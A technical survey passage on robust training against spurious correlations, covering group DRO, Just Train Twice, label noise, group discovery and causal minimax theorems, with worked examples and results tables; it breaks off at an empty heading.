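CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. Counts from Zhou and colleagues imply that 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, while 48% of the dark-haired people are men. Dark hair is the more common label for both genders, so a model given only gender would always predict "dark". Gender can therefore only work as a shortcut together with other evidence, for instance if the model requires clearer signs of blond hair in a man than in a woman. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

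In MultiNLI, the model is given a pair of sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model can often guess "contradiction" from one of these words without comparing the sentences. A simple search for these words assigns the examples to groups.

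### Groups that do not match the shortcut

The argument for group DRO fails if the groups do not separate the exceptions from the other examples. Suppose someone groups the 1,000 bird photographs by background alone. Each group then has 475 ordinary pictures and 25 exceptions, so every mixture of the groups contains 5% exceptions. The background rule has an error of 0.05 in both groups and the shape rule has an error of 0.10, so group DRO selects the background rule. Grouping by bird alone gives the same result.

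Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which correcting one group makes another worse. A feature $S$ and a label $Y$ each take the values 0 and 1. In the first group, $S=1$ always comes with $Y=1$, while $S=0$ gives no information about the label. In the second group, $S=0$ always comes with $Y=0$, while $S=1$ gives no information. Raising the weight of the second group weakens the link between $S=1$ and $Y=1$ but strengthens the link between $S=0$ and $Y=0$. If both values of $S$ are equally common in each group, then for any share $w$ of the first group,

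$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid S=0) = \frac{1+w}{2} - \frac{w}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

No mixture of the groups removes the correlation between $S$ and $Y$. A rule that predicts $Y$ from $S$ is wrong on a quarter of each group, so it cannbe seen from the group losses that the rule misclassifies every example with $S=0$ and $Y=1$.

Zhou and colleagues tested such mismatches on three datasets. They divided CelebA into two conflicting groups and MultiNLI into three. No mixture of the CelebA groups contains more than 2.7% blond men. The third dataset contained tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, with the author's variety of English as the shortcut. The mismatched groups were the four varieties, a division someone might well choose in practice. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the correctly matched groups.

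| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, matched groups | Group DRO, mismatched groups | Group-conditional DRO, mismatched groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mismatched groups, group DRO did no better than ERM, give or take three points. The last column is the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose. Group-conditional DRO lets the adversary reweight examples inside each group as well as the groups themselves:

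$$q(g) \le \frac{p(g)}{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{N} \le q(x,y \mid g) \le \frac{1}{\beta\, n_g}$$

Here $p(g)$ is the group's share of the training data, $n_g$ is its size, $N$ is the total number of examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit the two kinds of reweighting. Because of the lower bound, a smaller fraction of examples gains weight in a large group than in a small one. On CelebA this recovered most of the lost accuracy, although average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 89.3%. The adversary can again pick out individual examples, so the method may also regain some of CVaR's sensitivity to noisy labels. Zhou and colleagues also chose their settings using a validation set divided into the correct groups, so the method still depended partly on knowing those groups.

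Group DRO loses less accuracy when the mismatch between its groups and the shortcut is less severe. To define groups in CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender and 37.8% for ERM. A stand-in for the shortcut can therefore be good enough if it follows the shortcut closely and the groups also separate the labels.

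### Changes inside a group

Group DRO assumes that the pictures within each group will look the same in use as they did in training. This is a strong assumption for a group of 56 photographs, which may not be typical of all waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues therefore place a Wasserstein ball around each group. Their hierarchical set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g Q_g$ in which each $Q_g$ satisfies

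$$W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \epsilon_g, \qquad \epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

The distance $W_\infty$ limits the largest move instead of the average one, so the adversary cannot move any example further than $\epsilon_g$. Small groups get larger balls. In CelebA, the radius for blond men is about seven times the radius for dark-haired women. The adversary cannot change labels, and it moves the network's internal representation $z(X)$ of a picture instead of its pixels. In place of the exact worst case, training minimises an upper bound on it:

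$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \sup_{\|z' - z(X)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell(\theta; z', Y) \Big]$$

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed one small group in each of three datasets between training and testing.

| Dataset and changed group | In training | In testing | Group DRO, worst group | Hierarchical set, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | No glasses | Glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |
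| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | Waterfowl | Seabirds | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits, red digits from 5 to 9 | Upright | Rotated by 90° | 65.9% | 71.8% |

On the original CelebA test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 89.3% and 90.4%. Adding glasses lowered group DRO's score by nearly 30 points, so a good score on the usual test does not guarantee that a model recognises blond hair on men in general. The hierarchical set prevented less than half of this loss. On Waterbirds, the switch to seabirds lowered group DRO's score by only about two points, from 94.1% on the original test with corrected labels.

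### More than one shortcut

According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and others, 2023) showed that mitigating one shortcut increases a model's dependence on the rest.

In the bird example, group DRO can replace one spurious rule with another. Suppose each photograph also carries a coloured date stamp, and the colour matches the kind of bird in 92% of the pictures in every group. ERM still selects the background rule, which has an average error of 0.05. Group DRO with the four usual groups rejects that rule. It selects the stamp rule instead, because that rule has an error of 0.08 in each group, compared with 0.10 for the shape rule. Its worst-group accuracy of 92% looks high because no group isolates the pictures with the wrong stamp.

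Dividing each group again by the colour of the stamp would solve the problem, since the stamp rule would then be wrong on every picture in four of the eight groups. But only two of the 1,000 photographs would show a waterbird on land with the wrong stamp. In general, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the number of groups is the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of every shortcut:

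$$m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}_1| \times |\mathcal{A}_2| \times \cdots \times |\mathcal{A}_k|$$

Combining two labels with ten shortcuts that each take two values gives 2,048 groups. Split this way, the Waterbirds training set would average 2.3 pictures per group, and many rare combinations would have none.

Researchers often avoid this growth by simplifying the problem. Delzer and Bender consider one shortcut at a time in their comparison of methods, although they acknowledge that several can be active at once. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of eight demographic identities correlate with the label "toxic". Pairing each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. For group DRO, they used only four groups, based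 on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities, but they still measured accuracy on all 16.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is. CVaR needs no group labels, and in principle a small enough $\alpha$ makes it an upper bound on the loss of every group. But the bound can be very loose, because the worst examples may come from many groups.

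Liu and colleagues propose a simpler method, which also gives more weight to difficult examples but selects them only once:

1. Train an identification model with ERM and stop early, after $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies, which form the error set.
3. Copy each example in the error set so that it appears $\lambda$ times, and keep one copy of everything else.
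4. Train a new model with ERM on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose the identification model for the bird photographs has learned exactly the background rule. Its error set is then the 50 exceptions. Among pictures with a land background and the shape of a waterbird, using three copies of each exception raises the average number of waterbirds from 22.5 to 67.5, while the average number of landbirds is still 47.5. The best guess for these pictures changes from "landbird" to "waterbird", so the second model does best by following the shape. This remains true up to 170 copies. Beyond that, the exceptions are so common that a model does best by learning the reverse of the original shortcut.

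The method works only if the first model learns the shortcut and stops before it fits the exceptions. If it trains for too long, it may classify every training example correctly and leave the error set empty. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how many of the errors should be exceptions. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that follow the correlation, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the model departs from the shortcut. Bayes' rule gives

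$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, exceptions make up 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data.

The real error set on Waterbirds was less clean. Liu and colleagues found that it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set but only 1.2% of the training data. Their figures imply that the two groups of exceptions together made up about 46% of the error set, and that just over half consisted of waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that these appear because waterbirds are the rarer label, at 23% of the training pictures. This accidental correction for the rare label helped, since removing the waterbirds on water from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every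 picture in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so the mix of groups matters, not the particular pictures.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Liu and colleagues tuned all the methods with a validation set that had group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
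| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. On CivilComments, giving the two labels equal weight was enough to match group DRO, so the result there may be weak evidence about shortcuts.

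CVaR did worse partly because it selects a new set of examples to upweight at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in that set fluctuated between 1% and 10%. When Liu and colleagues updated their own method's error set every ten passes, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%. Updating it every 50 passes did no harm, with an accuracy of 88.6%.

Just Train Twice still needs some group labels to choose $T$ and $\lambda$, because the right values depend on the data. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM on both. A small labelled set may be enough. With 119 labelled validation pictures, the method reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, but with half that number it fell to 76.0%.

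### Mislabelled examples

Any method that treats errors as a sign of a neglected group will also select mislabelled examples. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped a random 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, a method that retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%.

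Group DRO did no better, falling from 90.6% to 52.2% even though it used group labels. The bird example suggests why. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the recorded labels define the groups, the group "waterbirds on land" will contain, on average, 47.5 mislabelled landbirds and only 22.5 of its real members. About two-thirds of this small group is then mislabelled, and group DRO gives it as much importance as any other group.

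Jo and colleagues propose an alternative called POTER, which gives more weight to training examples that fit a reference distribution, rather than using the loss to choose weights. It builds this distribution from validation examples with correct labels and known groups, making the rare groups common, and compares each training example with the reference examples of the same label. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it does not look like the real waterbirds on land. With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER had a worst-group accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 90.9% on the original data.

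### Clusters and uncertain groups

Another approach is to look for groups in the network's internal representations. GEORGE (2020) clusters the representations of a model trained with ERM, then runs group DRO on the clusters. Garg and colleagues also describe XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the data and forms groups from each network's confident mistakes on the other half.

Clusters are useful only if they separate the exceptions to the spurious correlation. Zhou and colleagues divided their tweets into eight clusters by meaning. Group DRO on these clusters reached 32.8% worst-group accuracy, slightly below ERM at 34.3%. Group-conditional DRO reached 45.1%, but its results varied widely between runs.

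*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports a better result from clustering separately within each class. The method starts from TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, and applies group DRO to the clusters. It changes only 0.016% of the model's parameters and uses no true group labels for training or for choosing settings. Averaged over five benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for GEORGE. The improvement was much smaller on census income data, from 66.8% to 71.1% when the training and test data came from the same state.

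Clustering within each class may help for the same reason as defining groups by both label and shortcut. If the clusters match the backgrounds, clustering within each bird class produces the four groups that group DRO needs. But separating the classes also gives a rare class more weight, which alone could explain part of the gain.

Some examples don't belong clearly to one group, such as a bird on a shoreline with both land and water in view. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, let such a picture belong partly to two groups. They train a separate classifier on a small set of examples with group labels to estimate the probability of each shortcut value. The label of the bird is known, so only the background is uncertain. If $\hat{Q}_{ig}$ is the estimated probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$, and $\tilde{n}_g = \sum_i \hat{Q}_{ig}$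 is the group's effective size, their method, PG-DRO, minimises

$$\max_g \Big\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g} \sum_{i} \hat{Q}_{ig}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \Big\}$$

If a landbird's background has a probability of $0.7$ of being water and $0.3$ of being land, 70% of its loss counts towards the group of landbirds on water and 30% towards the group of landbirds on land. The second term puts more emphasis on small groups, which are easier to overfit. PG-DRO with group labels only on the validation set matched group DRO with group labels on all the data, and its performance dropped only slightly when just 5% of the validation set had group labels.

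### Using no group labels at all

A few methods avoid group labels even for tuning. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from a fully trained model, which may fit the exceptions as well as the ordinary examples. The model fits the ordinary examples with one shared rule but fits each exception separately, so a small disturbance of the input changes its predictions on the exceptions much more often. The method applies one fixed disturbance to every training example and retrains with more weight on the examples whose predictions change. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups.

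A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) gives an even higher figure for DISC, a 2023 method that also uses no group labels. The table compares these results with those of methods that use more information.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.7% | 88.7% | Ghosal and Li |
| PG-DRO | Validation set | 91.0% | 90.0% | Ghosal and Li |
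| PG-DRO | 5% of the validation set | 89.2% | 89.4% | Ghosal and Li |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | Not reported | *SAGE* |
| Disturbed inputs | None | 80.8% | Not reported | Kumar |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the papers trained their models differently. ERM, for example, scored 57.3% on Waterbirds in Kumar's experiments and 72.6% in those of Liu and colleagues. DISC also uses another kind of prior knowledge, a "concept bank" of candidate shortcuts. Jo and colleagues explain in their paper on hierarchical sets that DISC divides the data with this bank, so it may miss a shortcut that the bank doesn't contain.

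## Checking whether the worst case favours causal features

Group DRO selects the shape rule in the bird example because one of the mixtures in its uncertainty set makes the background useless. Statisticians who study causality define the uncertainty set more generally, by the interventions that could change the data. They have proved theorems about when the minimax predictor, which has the smallest worst-case loss over the set, relies only on causes of the label. These theorems depend on a few conditions, and a model with two inputs is enough to show what happens when the conditions fail.

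### Structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use this example:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0,s)$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance $s$, independent in each equation. The label $Y$ is a number, and the loss is the squared error. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_2$ serves as the shortcut feature because it predicts $Y$ well as long as nothing disturbs the third equation.

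An intervention replaces one or more of the structural equations and leaves the others unchanged. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, explains that a regression equation only describes which values tend to occur together, while a structural equation also implies what would happen if someone changed one of the causes. This relies on autonomy, the assumption that changing the mechanism behind one variable does not alter the others. Jakobsen stresses that purely observational data cannot refute such assumptions, so they rest on expert judgement.

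Autonomy makes causes useful for prediction when the distribution shifts. If an intervention doesn't change the equation for $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) traces this fact to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Suppose we have data from two environments, with $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, while regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second.

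Bühlmann also connects this stability to the worst case. In a linear model, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error over all environments that neither act directly on $Y$ nor change how $Y$ depends on the inputs. These environments can change the inputs by any amount. Real uncertainty sets are much smaller, so it matters how much of this full set is needed for the worst case to favour the causal coefficients.

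### Two environments that both reward the shortcut

Take a predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$, and write $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_2$ for the noise in the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$. Substituting the equations into $Y - a_1X_1 - a_2X_2$ gives the error

$$(1 - a_1 - a_2)\,X_1 + (1 - a_2)\,\varepsilon_Y - a_2\,\varepsilon_2$$

The three parts are independent, so their variances add up to the expected loss:

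$$R_s(a_1, a_2) = (1 - a_1 - a_2)^2 s + (1 - a_2)^2 s + a_2^2$$

Setting $a_1 = 1 - a_2$ removes the first term, and the best weight on $X_2$ is then $s/(s+1)$. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the average $s$ is 15, so ERM puts a weight of $15/16$, or about 0.94, on the shortcut.

DRO over the same two environments does no better. Every predictor's loss is at least as high at $s = 20$ as at $s = 10$, so the worst case is always the noisier environment, and the minimax weight on $X_2$ is $20/21$, or about 0.95. Worst-case training therefore relies on the shortcut slightly more than ERM does. The optimisation is working correctly, because both predictors have a loss below 1 in both environments, whereas the causal predictor, with weights $(1, 0)$, has losses of 10 and 20.

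Arjovsky and colleagues want the predictor to do well even in an environment that fixes $X_2$ at a million. There the squared error of either shortcut predictor is close to a trillion, while the causal predictor does as well as before. But no mixture of the two training environments resembles this one, so DRO's objective does not account for it.

### One intervention can be enough

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove four results about which interventions make the causal predictor minimax. They write $X$ for all the inputs together and assume

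$$H \leftarrow \varepsilon_H, \qquad X \leftarrow h_2(H, \varepsilon_X), \qquad Y \leftarrow f(X) + \xi, \qquad \xi = h_1(H, \varepsilon_Y)$$

The causal function $f$ gives the part of $Y$ that comes from its causes, and $\xi$ is the rest, with mean zero. The hidden variable $H$ influences both the inputs and the label, which is called confounding, so the inputs can carry information about $\xi$.

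A feature caused by the label also fits this form. In the example, $X_2$ contains the noise $\varepsilon_Y$, so we can treat $\varepsilon_Y$ as the hidden variable. This noise then appears in the equations for both $Y$ and $X_2$, and the causal function is $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$.

Now take any other predictor $g$ and any intervention $i$ on the inputs. Since $Y - g(X) = (f(X) - g(X)) + \xi$, expanding the square gives

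$$\mathbb{E}_i[(Y - g(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}_i[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))]$$

The first term measures how far $g$ departs from the causal function. The second is the same for every predictor and every intervention. A shortcut can lower the loss only through the third term, which is negative when $g$ uses the inputs to predict part of $\xi$. For the predictor with a weight of $20/21$ on $X_2$, in the environment with $s = 20$, the three terms are 19.05, 20 and −38.10, for a total loss of 0.95.

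Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes $X$ independent of $H$. Proposition 3.1 states that if the set contains at least one such intervention, the causal function is a minimax solution. The proof has three steps:

1. The causal function has a loss of exactly $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention, because the first and third terms vanish when $g = f$.
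2. Under the confounding-removing intervention, $X$ is independent of $\xi$, which has mean zero. The third term therefore vanishes for every $g$, and the first cannot be negative, so no predictor has a loss below $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ there.
3. Every predictor's worst-case loss is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$, and the causal function achieves this value.

The other interventions in the set make no difference, even if the shortcut helps prediction under all of them. But the proof assumes that the function $f$ and the distribution of $\xi$ are the same under every intervention in the set, and that the model can represent $f$.

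### Adding a third environment

Suppose we add a third environment with $s = 20$, in which $X_2$ is pure noise with a variance of 10, unrelated to $X_1$ and $Y$. The loss there is

$$20\,(1 - a_1)^2 + 20 + 10\,a_2^2$$

No predictor can have a loss below 20 in this environment, and only the causal predictor reaches 20. Its losses in the other two environments are 10 and 20, so its worst-case loss is 20 and it is the unique minimax predictor. The table gives the losses of the four predictors, with equal amounts of data from each environment.

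| Training | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Loss, $s=10$ | Loss, $s=20$ | Loss, third environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, first two environments | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 46.4 |
| DRO, first two environments | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 47.2 |
| ERM, all three | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 25.3 |
| DRO, all three | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

With the new data, ERM puts less weight on the shortcut, but only DRO drops it. Dropping it raises the loss considerably where the shortcut works, and the average loss over the three environments rises from 11.1 to 16.7.

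Arjovsky and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion about worst-case training. Their Proposition 2 states that, under standard regularity conditions, a predictor that minimises the largest environment loss is also a stationary point of a weighted average

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(g), \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0$$

*Invariant Risk Minimization* concludes that neither ERM nor robust training would ever find the causal predictor, and uses this to motivate the method it is named after, which looks for features with the same best classifier in every environment. The conclusion is correct for the first two environments, because any weighting of them gives an average $s$ between 10 and 20, which keeps the weight on $X_2$ between 0.91 and 0.95.

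With the third environment, the proposition still holds but no longer rules out the causal predictor. At the weights $(1,0)$, raising $a_2$ slightly would lower the loss in both of the original environments, so a weighted average of the losses can be stationary there only if it puts all its weight on the third environment. Ordinary training on that environment alone would find the causal predictor. In this example, DRO amounts to choosing which environment in the set to train on, so it depends on the set including a suitable one.

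The intervention must also remove every shortcut at once. Suppose there is a second shortcut $X_3$, which also equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $X_3$ works and $X_2$ is pure noise, and in the other they swap roles. In both environments, $s = 20$ and the pure noise has variance 10. DRO still uses both shortcuts, even though each fails in one environment. The minimax predictor puts a weight of 0.65 on each shortcut and 0.35 on $X_1$. Its loss is 7.1 in both environments, compared with 20 for the causal predictor, because one of the shortcuts always works.

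The four bird groups satisfy the condition for the background, because giving them equal weight is like intervening to assign the backgrounds at random, which removes confounding.

### Strong interventions that leave the shortcut partly intact

Many realistic shifts weaken a shortcut without removing it. Proposition 3.2 covers linear models in this situation. It states that the causal function is the unique minimax solution if

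$$\sup_i \; \lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}_i[XX^\top]\big) = \infty$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. In other words, the set must contain interventions that spread the inputs arbitrarily widely in every direction. Adding random shifts of unlimited size to all the inputs would do this.

Suppose $s$ is still 20 and interventions can add independent noise to $X_2$ with variance up to $v$. The noise obscures the signal from $Y$ but doesn't remove it. The worst case is a variance of $v$, and the minimax weight on $X_2$ is $20/(21+v)$.

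| Largest added variance $v$ | Minimax weight on $X_2$ | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss of the causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 20 |

The weight approaches zero but is never zero for finite $v$. Shifting $X_2$ alone is enough here because $X_1$ carries no information about the noise in $Y$. The theorem requires shifts in every direction because, in general, we don't know which inputs are confounded.

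When the causal function is not minimax, Proposition 3.3 limits how far a better predictor can be from it. If $g$ has a worst-case loss no higher than that of $f$, then

$$\sup_i \; \mathbb{E}_i[(f(X) - g(X))^2] \le 4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two predictors under an intervention, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\xi$, then the third term of the decomposition is at least $-2d\sigma$, so the loss of $g$ is at least $d^2 + \sigma^2 - 2d\sigma$. The loss can therefore be as low as $\sigma^2$ only if $d \le 2\sigma$. The same bound proves Proposition 3.2, because if the coefficients of two linear models differed, $d$ would grow without limit as the inputs did.

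The bound is loose in the example. With $v = 100$, the mean squared difference between the minimax and causal predictors is 3.3, while the theorem's upper bound is 80.

### When the set is wrong

A predictor that keeps some of the shortcut relies on training with the right set of interventions. Proposition 3.4 compares this set with the interventions that actually occur. If the set includes all of them, the minimax predictor's worst-case loss is no higher than the causal function's, but otherwise it can be higher.

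Suppose we train for an added variance of up to 100, so that the weight on $X_2$ is 0.17. This leaves some room for error, because the loss stays below the causal predictor's 20 until the variance reaches 221. But the loss keeps growing with the variance, and at 1,000 it is 41.3, while the causal predictor's is still 20. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that departing from the causal function makes sense only if one has reason to believe that the real interventions do not go far beyond the chosen set.

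Even if the causal function $f$ is minimax, it may not be possible to learn it from the training data. In the three-environment example, the training data included the environment without the shortcut. Without such an environment, the data must determine $f$ in some other way. Christiansen and colleagues show that this is enough to learn the minimax function when a confounding-removing intervention keeps the inputs within the range seen in training. Outside that range, the model class must also fix how $f$ continues, for instance as a straight line. They also construct a family of models that agree on the training data but respond differently to the same interventions, so any predictor other than the causal one can have an arbitrarily large loss under one of these models.

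### Nonlinear models and images

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for nonlinear functions, the causal function $f$ is the unique minimax solution if the set contains interventions that fix all the inputs at any chosen values. If another function $g$ differs from $f$ at some point, an intervention can set the inputs to that point, and the loss of $g$ is then the noise variance plus the squared difference between the two functions.

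A model trained on photographs receives pixels rather than separate measurements of the causes. The pixels depend in some unknown way on underlying variables such as the bird and the background. Bing and colleagues show that, if the pixels preserve all the information about these variables, worst-case training over interventions on them still determines a unique prediction rule for every image that could arise. But it does not determine the variables, because any invertible re-encoding of them can give the same predictions. A model could therefore pass every worst-case test without containing a separate, recognisable representation of the bird.

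These interventions apply to the underlying variables, not the pixels. For example, an intervention might change the background of a photograph while keeping the bird. Adding noise to all the pixels alike doesn't change these variables separately, which is one way to understand why a plain Wasserstein ball weakens the useful feature along with the shortcut.

### Stable features that are not causes

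The minimax predictor may also use an effect of the label if that effect is reliable. Suppose we add to the example an input $X_3$ that equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, and that no intervention changes its equation. With $s = 20$, a predictor that uses $X_1$ and $X_3$ has a loss of 0.95 whatever happens to $X_2$, compared with 20 for $X_1$ alone. This does not contradict Proposition 3.1, because replacing $X_2$ with noise is not confounding-removing when $X_3$ still carries information about the noise in $Y$.

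Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study the set of inputs that captures as much of this stable information as possible, called the stable blanket. It contains:

- the direct causes of $Y$
- the direct effects of $Y$ that interventions do not change, either directly or through another effect of $Y$
- the other direct causes of those effects

In every environment, the best predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as good as the best one based on the direct causes. The stable-blanket predictor is also minimax among all predictors if the interventions are strong enough, which roughly means that for each environment there is another with the same distribution of the stable inputs, in which the remaining inputs add no information about $Y$.

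Kühne and colleagues give an example in which this condition fails. $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss, and interventions can change $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, in any way. Another input, $X_1$, copies $Y$ exactly if $X_2 = 0$ and with error probability $p$ if $X_2 = 1$. Since $X_1$ depends on an input that interventions can change, the stable blanket is empty, and the stable predictor gives both outcomes a probability of one half, for a squared error of 0.25. Although interventions affect $X_1$, a predictor that relies on it has a squared error of at most $p(1-p)$ in every environment, or 0.09 if $p$ is 0.1.

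Another test used a physical device, a tunnel with a controllable light source and sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no label computed from the first infrared sensor. An opponent tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 interventions on the sensors at the third position. The predictor that used every input had the highest error when the opponent could choose from most of the interventions. A method that selected stable inputs from three training environments had the lowest error, or tied for it, when the opponent had about five or more interventions to choose from.

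A causal graph drawn from the device's documentation would have given a worse answer. It implied that only the settings of the light source were safe to use, but the method also selected the sensors at the second position. Observational data can sometimes show that a causal graph is wrong, although they cannot prove one right. Here, statistical tests rejected some of the independences that the graph implied, possibly because background light reached all the sensors.

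For image classifiers, worst-case training favours features whose relation to the label holds across all the distributions considered in training. A bird's shape is arguably an effect of its species rather than a cause, but worst-case training still favours it because it does not change with the scenery.

### Unequal noise

Proposition 3.1 assumes that the noise in $Y$ is the same in every environment, but the first two environments already violate this assumption. The causal predictor was still minimax with the third environment because that environment was as noisy as any other. If its noise is lower, the result changes.

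Give the third environment $s = 10$ instead of 20, and leave the variance of $X_2$ there at 10. To keep the algebra simple, consider only predictors with $a_1 = 1 - a_2$. The losses that matter are

$$\underbrace{20\,(1-a_2)^2 + a_2^2}_{\text{shortcut works, } s = 20} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{10 + 20\,a_2^2}_{\text{shortcut fails, } s = 10}$$

At $a_2 = 0$ the losses are 20 and 10, and the larger one now comes from the environment where the shortcut works. DRO therefore raises the weight on $X_2$ until the two losses are equal, at $a_2 = 0.25$. If $a_1$ is free, the weight is 0.29. The environment that should expose the shortcut has too low a loss to keep this weight at zero.

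An obvious remedy is to subtract a baseline $r_e$ from the loss in each environment and minimise the largest difference:

$$\min_g \max_e \; \big\{ R_e(g) - r_e \big\}$$

Arjovsky and colleagues mention this as a way to stop noisy environments from dominating. The minimax weight on the shortcut, $X_2$, depends on the baseline. The table shows this weight for four baselines, again with $a_1 = 1 - a_2$.

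| Baseline subtracted | Third environment with $s=20$ | Third environment with $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance of $Y$ | 0.37 | 0 |
| Variance of the noise in $Y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest achievable loss | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Subtracting the noise variance from the loss works in both cases. The causal predictor then scores zero in every environment, and every other predictor scores above zero where the shortcut fails, so the proof of Proposition 3.1 applies again. But we don't know this variance in advance. It equals the causal predictor's loss, and we have not found that predictor yet, so we need an outside estimate, for instance from repeated measurements of the label.

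Subtracting the variance of $Y$ is easier because it requires only the labels. The resulting objective maximises the variance explained in the environment where the predictor explains least. It gives the causal answer when the third environment has the lowest noise. But when that environment has $s = 20$, the predictor explains less variance at $s = 10$, where the shortcut works, so the objective brings the shortcut back even though plain DRO had removed it.

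### Minimax regret

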